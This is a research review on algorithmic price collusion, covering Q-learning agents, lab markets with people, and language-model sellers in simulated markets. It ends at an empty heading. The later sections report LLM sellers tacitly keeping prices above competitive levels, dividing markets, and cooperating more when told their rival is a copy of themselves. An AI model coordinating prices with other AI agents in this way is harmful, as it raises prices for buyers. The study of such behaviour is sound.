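### Linked learning errors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call the correlated errors of agents that learn side by side "spontaneous coupling". Their agents have no memory of past prices, so each keeps one estimate per price and updates only the estimate for the price it just charged.

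In the two-price market, for example, each seller earns 0.22 per round while both charge the low price, and their estimates for that price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither seller is using it. A seller switches once its estimate for the low price drops below its estimate for the high one. If both switch at about the same time, each earns 0.34 and the high price looks like a good choice. A seller that switches alone earns 0.12 and soon goes back. The sellers tend to switch together because they have been through the same rounds and have similar estimates. Eventually one of them tries the low price again and earns 0.37, and the period of high prices ends.

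This mechanism is sensitive to differences between the learners. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves that collusion disappears when one memoryless agent never explores and the other keeps exploring. Two agents that never explore can still collude to some extent. In simulations with less extreme differences, the agent that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and exploits the slower one, which weakens collusion. Some collusion still survives when firms choose their own exploration rates.

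Differences in timing have a similar effect. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two agents that run the same algorithm but update their prices at random moments, and varies how often those updates coincide. Memoryless agents stop colluding when their updates rarely coincide, because they can no longer move to the high price together.

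Algorithms other than Q-learning can also produce seemingly collusive prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds such prices among several standard bandit algorithms, which learn the average payoff of each option by trial and error. Firms can reach these prices while running what look like independent pricing experiments.

The original researchers accept that some high prices arise in this way, but not the ones in their own experiment. They call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious when the agents have failed to find a profitable price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker and his co-authors, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that agents with random exploration learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their memoryless agents set near-competitive prices, which supports this view because linked errors do not require memory. But the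 17.5% gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated suggests that the punishments deter only simple price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete, which puts the original result somewhere between genuine and spurious collusion.

The timing experiments of Conjeaud and colleagues also show that memory can make collusion less dependent on synchronised learning if the agents have up-to-date information. Agents that responded to the rival's current price continued to collude even when their updates rarely coincided, whereas agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed frequent simultaneous updates to collude. This fits Klein's result, in which the sellers never moved at the same time but could always respond to the rival's latest price.

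## Q-learning agents facing rivals they did not train with

The simulations in the previous section scored each agent against the partner it had trained with. The rematching test stops the learning and pairs agents from separate training runs. Prices should stay high if each agent learned a strategy that also works with new partners, and fall if each pair learned only a convention that works between the two of them.

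### How far prices fall

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs of agents at each of eight cost levels, in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues but with 20 possible prices. Quality rose in step with cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every level and only the prices differed. With their training partners, the agents averaged a collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. A forced price cut led to the usual drop and recovery in prices.

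The new pairs combined agents from runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. The agents started at random prices and no longer learned. Their profits over the first 1,000 rounds averaged about the competitive level. Playing longer made no difference, because two agents following fixed tables with 400 possible situations must start repeating their play within 400 rounds.

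In a second version, each agent kept its own costs but met a rival whose costs could differ from its old partner's. The index fell by 72% on average, from about 0.80 to 0.22. Oddly, the drop was largest when the new rival's costs were the same as the old partner's, or nearly so. When the two sellers' costs were unequal, most of the remaining profit went to the lower-cost seller, so it is weak evidence that any joint arrangement had survived.

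Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale, with 2,000 random matchings drawn from their 1,024 pairs. They averaged over every possible pair of starting prices. Their price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7.4% of the matchings ended up below the competitive price.

Calvano and colleagues had already tried a form of rematching in their 2020 paper, in which the agents kept learning. The profit-based index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it began to recover, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". The two results are similar once they are put on the same scale. A price index of 0.13 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and two sellers that both charged 1.53 would score about 0.22 on the profit index.

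| Rematching test | Learning after the switch | Index with training partner | Index with new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On, without random exploration | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues, equal costs | Off | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues, unequal costs | Off | About 0.80 | About 0.22 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (price index) | Off | 0.67 | 0.13 |

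### Same price, different reactions

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, because a stranger punishes and recovers differently from the old partner.

In a made-up example, pairs A and B both settle at a price of 1.78 but recover from a price cut in different ways. In pair A, both sellers drop to 1.54, climb to 1.66 and return to 1.78. In pair B, both drop to 1.47 and go straight back to 1.78. Each routine works because both members of the pair follow it.

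Now A1 meets B2, and one of them cuts its price. A1 drops to 1.54 and B2 to 1.47, as they did with their old partners. But A1 has learned to raise its price after a round in which both sellers charged 1.54, and B2 after a round in which both charged 1.47. Neither has much experience of one seller at 1.54 and the other at 1.47. Their table entries for that situation date mostly from early training, when the old partner was pricing at random. Their next prices are therefore close to arbitrary, and the new pair has no learned way back to 1.78.

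Eschenbaum and colleagues took two real pairs of agents that had reached the same high price and traced where play led from every possible starting point. One pair always returned to the high price, while the other could also get stuck at other prices. When one agent from each pair played against the other, play ended in several places, depending on where it began.

Matching agents whose original pairs had reached the same price does little to help. In the larger test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, these matchings scored 0.138, almost the same as the rest. Two such agents would stay at their shared price if they started there, because each has learned to repeat it. But the score covers all 225 starting points, and evidently few of the others lead back to that price.

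The trained agents also failed to keep prices high with a partner that was ready to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted grim trigger, which started at a high price and would have kept it for as long as the agent did. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it and set off a permanent price war. The price index averaged 0.155 against nine different scripted rivals, and was no higher than 0.22 even against one that always charged the monopoly price. If the agents had learned in general that undercutting brings punishment, fewer of them should have undercut the grim trigger.

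The problem also occurs outside pricing. Eschenbaum and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Lanctot and others that agents trained together commonly overfit to one another. Machine learning researchers call the challenge of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting the zero-shot coordination problem.

### What further learning restores

A firm might let its agent keep learning after release. In the rematching test of Calvano and colleagues, the agents no longer made random choices but still updated their tables. Over roughly 40,000 rounds, profits recovered to somewhat below their original level. Switching random exploration back on restored them fully.

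Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored a fairly high index. In the markets with unequal costs, each seller's index ended between 0.65 and 0.88. They judged this relearning too slow for a real market, whereas Calvano and colleagues stressed that it took less than a tenth of the original training time.

How long 40,000 rounds would take depends on how often prices change. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that German petrol stations in a study by Assad and others changed their prices about once an hour. At that pace, recovery would take about four and a half years. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Amazon's interface for sellers allows at most 30 changes an hour. At that rate, recovery would take about eight weeks. The firms would lose profit in the meantime, and another change of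 partner would start the process again.

One likely reason that agents return to high prices even though they no longer explore is that their value estimates are too high for the new market. A price that earned 0.30 a round with the old partner has a value of about 6 in the agent's Q-table, while competitive profits justify only about 4.5. Each time the agent charges such a price and earns less than expected, it lowers its estimate, until another price looks better. The agent therefore tries many prices without choosing any at random.

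In a separate check, Calvano and colleagues similarly found that agents with very high starting values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly. But the same group later classed high prices that come from optimistic starting values as spurious, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out. Some of the recovered collusion may be spurious in this sense.

In both recovery experiments, the two sellers resumed learning together and ran the same algorithm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how an agent that keeps learning would fare against a rival that has stopped learning or learns differently. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which trained agents have only a limited number of rounds to adapt to unfamiliar opponents.

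### Agents that see only their own price

Eschenbaum and colleagues found one design that kept its high prices with new partners. These agents saw only their own last price, which shrank the table from 400 rows to 20. In the markets with higher costs, their index was high in training and almost the same with new partners. The researchers conclude that simple rules leave less room for overfitting. They warn that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on the general design of their software, even if each firm trained its own agent alone.

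Once such an agent stops learning, its next price depends only on its own last price, so it follows the same sequence of prices against any rival, even one that undercuts it in every round. This makes it less surprising that its price stays high when its partner changes.

An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so these prices do not meet the strict definition of collusion that Calvano and colleagues use. The prices also look fragile, because agents that kept learning in the new market did worse than they would have with fixed tables, as one would expect if they were gradually learning that undercutting is profitable. Buyers would still pay the high prices as long as both firms used fixed agents of this type.

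### Rivals that run a different algorithm

All these unfamiliar rivals were still Q-learning agents, usually with the same settings. A real firm might not face such a rival, since Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Researchers have rarely tested other combinations of agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) compare four earlier studies of Q-learning in two-seller markets and report that only Eschenbaum and colleagues tested any asymmetry between the agents.

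A deep Q-network replaces the table used in standard Q-learning with a neural network. Experience with one pair of prices then also changes the estimates for similar pairs, so the agent learns faster. Hettich found that two deep Q-networks consistently learned to collude and began to raise prices after about 20,000 rounds.

Each type therefore colludes with its own kind, but mixed pairs behave differently. Dorner's *Algorithmic Collusion: A Critical Review* (2021) reports that when a Q-learning agent was matched with a deep Q-network, one exploited the other instead of colluding. In other simulations, deep-learning agents soon outperformed Q-learning agents that had already finished training. A Q-learning agent with a fixed table reacts to the same prices in the same way every time, so a rival that is still learning can easily exploit it. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which manually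 overrode the prices of trained Q-learning agents, describes the agents as "easy to fool" and a serious risk for any firm that runs them without close supervision.

Carissimo and colleagues mention another exception, a 2022 study in which Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas tested Q-learning agents against particle-swarm optimisers. A particle-swarm optimiser tries a group of candidate prices and moves the whole group towards the most profitable ones. In its basic form, it has no rule for responding to a rival's last price, so mutual punishment could not explain high prices in such a market. A language model differs even more from a Q-learning agent, and Keppo and colleagues saw no sustained collusion between a language model and a pre-trained Q-learning agent.

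Programmers can also deliberately make an agent's behaviour depend on its partner. The algorithm in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* can learn to collude with a copy of itself and to price competitively against an ordinary competitor. Testing it against only one of these rivals would suggest either that it always colludes or that it never does.

### People as rivals

Werner (2025) put trained Q-learning agents into laboratory markets with people in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. The market was much simpler than the one above. Sellers had no costs and chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers, willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheapest seller and split evenly if sellers tied for the lowest price. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

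The most successful agents learned a win-stay, lose-shift rule, with 4 as the high price and 1 as the low price. With so few prices, the rule is simple enough for separately trained agents to learn it independently. The agents did not continue learning during the experiment.

In two-seller markets, prices were highest when algorithms ran both firms. One algorithm and one person produced prices similar to those of two people, though results varied widely because people adopted different strategies. In three-seller markets, prices were lower with one algorithm and two people than with three people. Prices could be higher than with three people when most of the firms used an algorithm, especially if the people were inexperienced.

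Werner assigned the algorithms to firms. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people decide whether to use the same win-stay, lose-shift agent. Their 300 participants played five repeated games in two-seller markets. A third always set their own prices. Another third could hand all pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, and the rest could ask for its recommendations and override them.

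Where people could hand over pricing completely, average profits per round were:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets its own prices | 95 | 50 |

Two algorithms playing each other always held the monopoly price of 4, and each earned 120 a round. A person facing one of these algorithms could have earned the same by charging 4 every time, but only about a quarter did so consistently. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets, the person followed a two-round cycle instead. They charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, which brought them all 60 buyers and a profit of 180. In the next round both charged 1 and earned 30 each. The algorithm then went back to 4, and the person undercut it again.

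This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round and the algorithm's owner 15. By playing it, the person gives up 15 a round and reduces the owner's earnings by 105. The participants had practised against the algorithm and seen figures on its past performance, so Normann and colleagues doubt that they misunderstood it. They think many participants simply wanted to beat their opponent.

Fewer people chose the algorithm as the games went on. In the first game, the average market price was about 3.2 where people could delegate and 2.5 where they had no algorithm. By the fifth game, it was 2.7 where they could delegate and 3.1 where they had no algorithm. This reversal may be partly due to which people chose not to delegate. Even in the first game, pairs who had both turned down the algorithm charged less than pairs who had never had the option.

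Prices were lowest when people could override the algorithm, at about 2.2 in the fifth game. The algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after a round in which both sellers charged 1 or both charged 4. When it recommended 1, people charged more in 32% to 43% of cases, depending on the game, which prolonged the price war. Two copies of the algorithm need only one round at 1 because they follow the same rule.

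In an experiment by Normann and Sternberg, one firm in a three-seller market used a hand-written version of tit-for-tat. Prices were significantly higher than among three people, although that firm earned significantly less than its rivals. Werner's single self-trained agent, by contrast, lowered prices in a market of the same size. The recovery rules may explain the difference, since tit-for-tat returns to a high price once the others do, while win-stay, lose-shift can require everyone to reach the low price together first.

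## Language-model sellers paired with copies of themselves

Q-learning agents do badly with new partners because each has adapted to the one it trained with. A language model hasn't adapted to a particular partner, and all sellers that use the same model start with the same tendencies. Two copies might therefore settle on high prices within a few hundred rounds, even though they never trained together.

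### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish and colleagues first tested whether five models could price sensibly without a rival, giving each model three attempts at running a monopoly. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so every time. They therefore used GPT-4 for both sellers in the main experiment, which was set in the standard two-seller market. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and each run lasted 300 rounds.

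Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different pricing strategies. P1 (the "profit prompt" below) also told the model not to do anything that undermines profitability. P2 (the "volume prompt") allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more.

Over the last 50 rounds, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of about 1.93, and combined profits came close to a monopolist's. With the volume prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55.

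Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the model whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and the copies answered yes in all 20 trials with each prompt. The wording of the volume prompt evidently changed which considerations the model acted on, since it gave the model no new information about demand.

### Reasoning about price wars

Fish and colleagues analysed 88,419 sentences from the plans that each seller wrote in every round. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 sentences came from sellers with the profit prompt.

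To test whether such reasoning affects prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round. They replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war, deleted its other notes, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the warnings raised the price by 0.039 on average. In a second set of trials, sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted the notes in both sets, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, although each trial measured only one round.

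Fish and colleagues also estimated how sellers reacted to each other's prices. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, a seller lowered its own in the next round by about 0.01 with the profit prompt and about 0.002 with the volume prompt. These reactions are too weak to deter undercutting, although Fish and colleagues interpret them as a scheme of rewards and punishments. If both sellers charged the monopoly price and one permanently cut to 1.66, the other would eventually come down only to about 1.88, based on the estimates for the profit prompt. The undercutter would earn about 0.39 a round instead of 0.34.

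These estimates are based on ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden price cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, the evidence that the sellers were wary of price wars is better than the evidence that they would have punished a rival effectively.

### Checks on the prompt, the market and the model

The appendix to the August 2026 version of the paper varies the experiment in six ways, all of which keep the same model on both sides.

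| Change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small random shocks to demand | 21 per prompt | Prices still above the competitive level, and higher with the profit prompt |
| One seller has a better product | 12 per prompt | Both prices above the competitive level; the better product costs more and earns more |
| One seller has the profit prompt, the other the volume prompt | 21 | Both prices above the competitive level; the seller with the volume prompt earns more |
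| Volume prompt with an instruction to prefer earlier profit | 12 | Average price 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4, profit prompt only | 21 | Average price 1.79 |
| Auctions instead of price-setting | 12 per prompt | Low bids with one prompt, nearly competitive bids with the other |

Fish and colleagues describe the third check as a test of "heterogeneous algorithmic pricing agents". The two sellers' prompts differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. Both sellers ran GPT-4, with the same goal, the same kind of market record and the same system of notes. The check shows that prices stay high when the sellers' prompts are worded differently, but it did not test a rival that runs another model.

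Its results also show that matched pairs can mislead a firm about which prompt to choose. Two sellers with the profit prompt earned more between them than two with the volume prompt. But when a seller with the profit prompt competed against one with the volume prompt, the seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more. The seller with the profit prompt also charged less than it would have against a copy of itself.

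The check on patience is weak because the added instruction, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, is true for any seller that discounts the future at all, including one patient enough to collude. The instruction may even have backfired, since price wars came up 1.7 times as often in the resulting plans as in plans written with the ordinary volume prompt.

GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, charged an average price of 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Its average profit was 0.27, only 43% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have earned about 0.32 each, so some runs must have included prices that were far too high, very unequal or unstable. The median run had a lower price (1.72) and a higher profit (0.29), so a few badly priced runs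 probably account for part of the high average price. The median run was still well above the competitive level.

In the auctions, two bidders competed for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Two perfectly collusive bidders would bid almost nothing and each earn half the item's value on average. Bidders whose prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits each earned 11.5% of the value, compared with 0.6% for those whose prompt stressed that higher bids win more often. Changing the wording was enough to remove nearly all the collusion. Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect in pricing, where a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost.

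### The case for pairing only identical models

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices. Two firms could each make two products, A and B. The price of each product started at 100 and fell by 0.5 for every unit of it the firms produced. One firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the other had the opposite costs. The market ran for 50 rounds, and the firms saw records of the last 15.

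Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about 1,440 a round. If each made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it would earn 1,800. In the run that Lin and colleagues describe most fully, two copies of GPT-4.1 arrived at this kind of division, which left each product with a single seller. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

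A firm that had left a market could have earned roughly 200 extra in one round by returning, but the firms stayed out. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models expected retaliation. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the firms were told in their prompt that making little or none of a product might be justified, especially when its costs were high. Of the six models tested, many divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

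Lin and colleagues paired each model only with itself so that they could attribute the results to "the intrinsic characteristics of the model architecture" rather than to interactions between different models. They also thought mixed pairs would be unfair, because a poor result might reflect mismatched strategies rather than poor decisions.

This reasoning works for studying what happens when many firms buy the same product, where a second model would only complicate the answer. But a same-model pair does not isolate the model's own characteristics, because the model is both the firm under study and its competitor. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude on both sides changes the firm and its competitor at once. If the GPT-4.1 pair divides the market and the Claude pair does not, GPT-4.1 may be more inclined to give up a market, or Claude may be more inclined to invade one. The matched results alone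 cannot distinguish these explanations. Lee's markets with sellers from different providers offer a more direct test.

Another solution is to give every model the same opponents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so differences in play between models cannot come from differences in how their opponents adapt.

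In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested language models against fixed-rule rivals and against each other. Firms chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The models behaved competitively against a rival that always made the competitive choice and against one that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round. When they played each other, they produced less, and prices sometimes reached about twice the competitive level.

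These results make it less likely that language models charge high prices only because they cannot work out how to compete. The same model also priced differently against different rivals, so high prices are not a fixed trait of the model. However, neither scripted rival would ever have joined in a high price, so a model willing to collude had nothing to gain from trying. A tit-for-tat rival would be a better test of that willingness.

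### A null result from longer runs

Keystone, an economics consultancy, repeated the pricing experiment with newer models and found no sustained collusion. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues paired two copies of GPT-4o, and separately two copies of o3-mini, a reasoning model. They ran each pair eight times, and each run lasted 3,000 rounds, ten times as long as in the original study. The o3-mini sellers came down to the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds. The GPT-4o sellers took longer, and in some runs they had not reached the competitive price by the end.

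Bagaria and colleagues used the same demand parameters and the profit prompt, which had produced the highest prices with GPT-4, so neither the parameters nor the prompt's wording can explain the difference. That leaves the two changes they name, the models and the number of rounds.

Run length probably accounts for much of the gap. The original experiment stopped at round 300. The o3-mini sellers' prices were still falling at that point, so a study of o3-mini that ended there would also have reported prices above the competitive level. The extra rounds gave the sellers more chances to try a lower price, but not a longer record to study, since they still saw only the last 100 rounds. If prices fall more easily than they recover, a longer run is more likely to end in competition.

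Prices also depend on which model the sellers use. Garra kept the prompts and the 300 rounds but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the volume prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The difference between the prompts therefore carried over to the new model, but the finding that both prompts raise prices did not. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests from Fish and others, includes a similar market with two competing sellers. Fish and others report that several Claude and Gemini models tend to set high prices in this market, to varying degrees.

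Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models compete harder because they react faster to their rivals. GPT-5.2's high prices are evidence against this, at least over 300 rounds. GPT-4o is also a poor example of a capable seller, since it found the monopoly price in only a third of its runs without a rival. It would not have met the standard Fish and colleagues set for their main experiment. The o3-mini result is more informative because that model always found the monopoly price alone but still competed when it had a rival.

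Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one time horizon. Running GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 for 3,000 rounds would show whether their high prices last. The answer matters most to buyers where prices change slowly, because 500 to 700 rounds take three to four weeks at one change an hour but one to two years at one change a day.

A model can behave differently with its copy if the software around it changes. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found high prices when sellers chose a single price each round using a full market record. The sellers moved towards competition when they instead periodically chose a probability for each price, using a summary of their own profits.

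### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Fish and colleagues did not tell the sellers in their experiment that each was facing a copy of itself. In a real market, a seller might know or guess this, which could affect its price even if nothing else changed.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Sellers choosing between a high and a low price often face the same incentives. The game lasted one round, so neither player could punish the other for defecting. The researchers told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%.

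With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

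The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so mostly out of self-interest. If a partner will make the same choice, the only realistic outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better. In Kundu and colleagues' formal version of this reasoning, a player considering a new move assumes that its partner will switch too with probability $b$ and otherwise keep its current move.

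The two-price example in Cao and Hu's model of shared advice shows how the rule works. Both sellers earn 2 a round at the low price and 3 at the high one, while a seller that charges the high price alone earns 1.5. Starting from the low price, a seller expects to gain by switching to the high one if

$$3b + 1.5(1-b) > 2$$

which is true when $b$ is above one third. At $b = 0$ the rule gives the ordinary competitive outcome, and at $b = 1$ it gives full cooperation. Critics of this reasoning object that a seller's choice does not cause its rival's choice, so the low price still earns more in either case. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in this way.

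If pricing agents followed the rule, two copies that knew about each other could charge high prices without any threat of a price war. The effect might not require real similarity, since Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. It might also be weaker in larger markets, because cooperation was much harder for the models when the game had more than two players.

Results from repeated games are less consistent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play 20 rounds of a public-goods game. Each player received 10 points a round and could keep them or put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, each point contributed left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. Some models were told only that they were playing "another AI agent", while others were told that their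 opponent had their own name. In the first two studies the name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

In the first study, the effect depended on the instructions. When both players were instructed to prioritise the common good, all four models contributed less if told they were playing against themselves. The reduction ranged from 0.4 points a round for Sonnet 4 to 2.8 for Qwen3. When both were instructed to maximise their own points, all four contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent and no longer asked for their reasoning. The differences were then much smaller, and some changed direction.

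The third study put four real copies of the same model in each game. When the models were told this, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was also instructed to serve the common good. Among models instructed to be selfish, Qwen3 contributed more and Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

Long and Teplica never named a different model as the opponent, so their results cannot separate the effect of facing a copy from the effect of seeing any model's name, or of seeing it repeatedly. In the first study, Sonnet 4 sometimes read the reminders as a hint to change its strategy.

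Labels can divide language-model agents even when the labels are false. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into groups that had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When the agents could see one another's model family, they split into camps by family, and the average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. They also formed camps when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but not when the labels were absent.

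None of these games had prices or customers, so they cannot show how much a seller would charge when competing with a copy of itself. They do suggest that if the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment had known one another's model, they might have set higher or lower prices, depending on the model and its instructions.

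## Markets that mix language models from different providers

When two copies of a model charge high prices, the cause could be the model's own tendencies or the fact that its rival shares them. Lee distinguished between these explanations in an October 2026 study that put models from four providers in one market.

Lee used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its provider's cheapest model and was set to the lowest available reasoning level. Every market had four sellers with equal costs and quality, and they could not communicate. The prompt was a shortened version of the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. It included the unit cost (1.00) and the permitted price range (0 to 5), but did not name the rivals' models.

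Lee tested 11 market compositions: four same-model markets, one market for each of the six possible pairs of models, with two sellers using each model, and one market with all four models. Each composition ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results cover the last 50 rounds of each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

### Results for the 11 compositions

The third column gives the score a mixed market would have if it matched the average of its members' same-model markets. A run counts as settled if at most five of the last 50 rounds included a price change by any seller.

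| Composition | Collusion index | Average of the same-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
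| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The most collusive market paired Gemini with Claude. It scored 0.92, higher than either model scored alone, and 19 of its 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. Pairing DeepSeek with Gemini also raised the score, from 0.24 for DeepSeek alone to 0.73. Pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT lowered the score, and the market with all four models scored almost zero.

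Some of these averages do not represent a typical run. Half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. An index of 0.24 therefore reflects how often each outcome occurred, not a moderate degree of collusion in every run.

### Why a negative index can mean very high prices

The GPT-only market had the lowest collusion index and the highest average price. At 2.62, that price was well above the monopoly price of 2.05, so the sellers were not competing. The index measures profit, which falls on both sides of the monopoly price. Lee's demand formula gives these results when all four sellers charge the same price:

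| All four sellers charge | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 2% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2.62 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2.71 | 81% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.03 | −0.40 |

A market priced at 2.71 gets the same index score as a competitive one, although its prices are twice as high. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where the index is negative. Four runs ended near the monopoly profit, and in two, prices fell below cost.

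Even a cartel would have no reason to set prices this high. If one seller cut its price from 3.00 to 2.00 while its rivals stayed at 3.00, its profit for that round would rise from 0.03 to 0.49. The GPT sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices.

Lee also classes four of the 20 Gemini runs as overpriced and describes them as frozen at 3.00, the price at which Gemini always opened. But Lee counts 18 Gemini runs with profits well above the competitive level. Sellers can't earn such profits at 3.00, so at least two of the four runs must have settled at a lower price. The sellers in these markets described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes, even though any of them could have earned far more by cutting its price.

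A negative index can also come from low prices. The Claude and GPT market had an index of −0.04 and an average price of 1.55. None of its runs was overpriced, and three ended with prices below cost. Lee scored buyers' outcomes from 0 (monopoly) to 1 (competition). The score was 0.85 in this market and −0.11 in the GPT-only market, though the second figure has a wide 95% interval, from −0.38 to 0.23.

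In Lee's market, overpricing alone cannot lower the index below −0.68, the value at which every seller earns zero profit. A seller that charges more than its cost cannot lose money, so any lower score means that someone sold at a loss.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), a separate project, ran same-model markets with nine models. It reports only the profit index and treats every negative score as destructive competition. With three sellers and the study's demand settings, this limit is about −0.92. Llama 3.1 8B scored −1.57, so its sellers must have charged less than cost at times. Three Qwen models scored between −0.55 and −0.68, which could result from either a price war or overpricing.

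Reporting a price index alongside the profit index avoids most of the confusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports both for two-seller markets. Two copies of Qwen3-8B scored 1.86 on price, far above the monopoly level, but −0.21 on profit. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 1.23 on price and 0.27 on profit, and reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs.

### From opening price to market price

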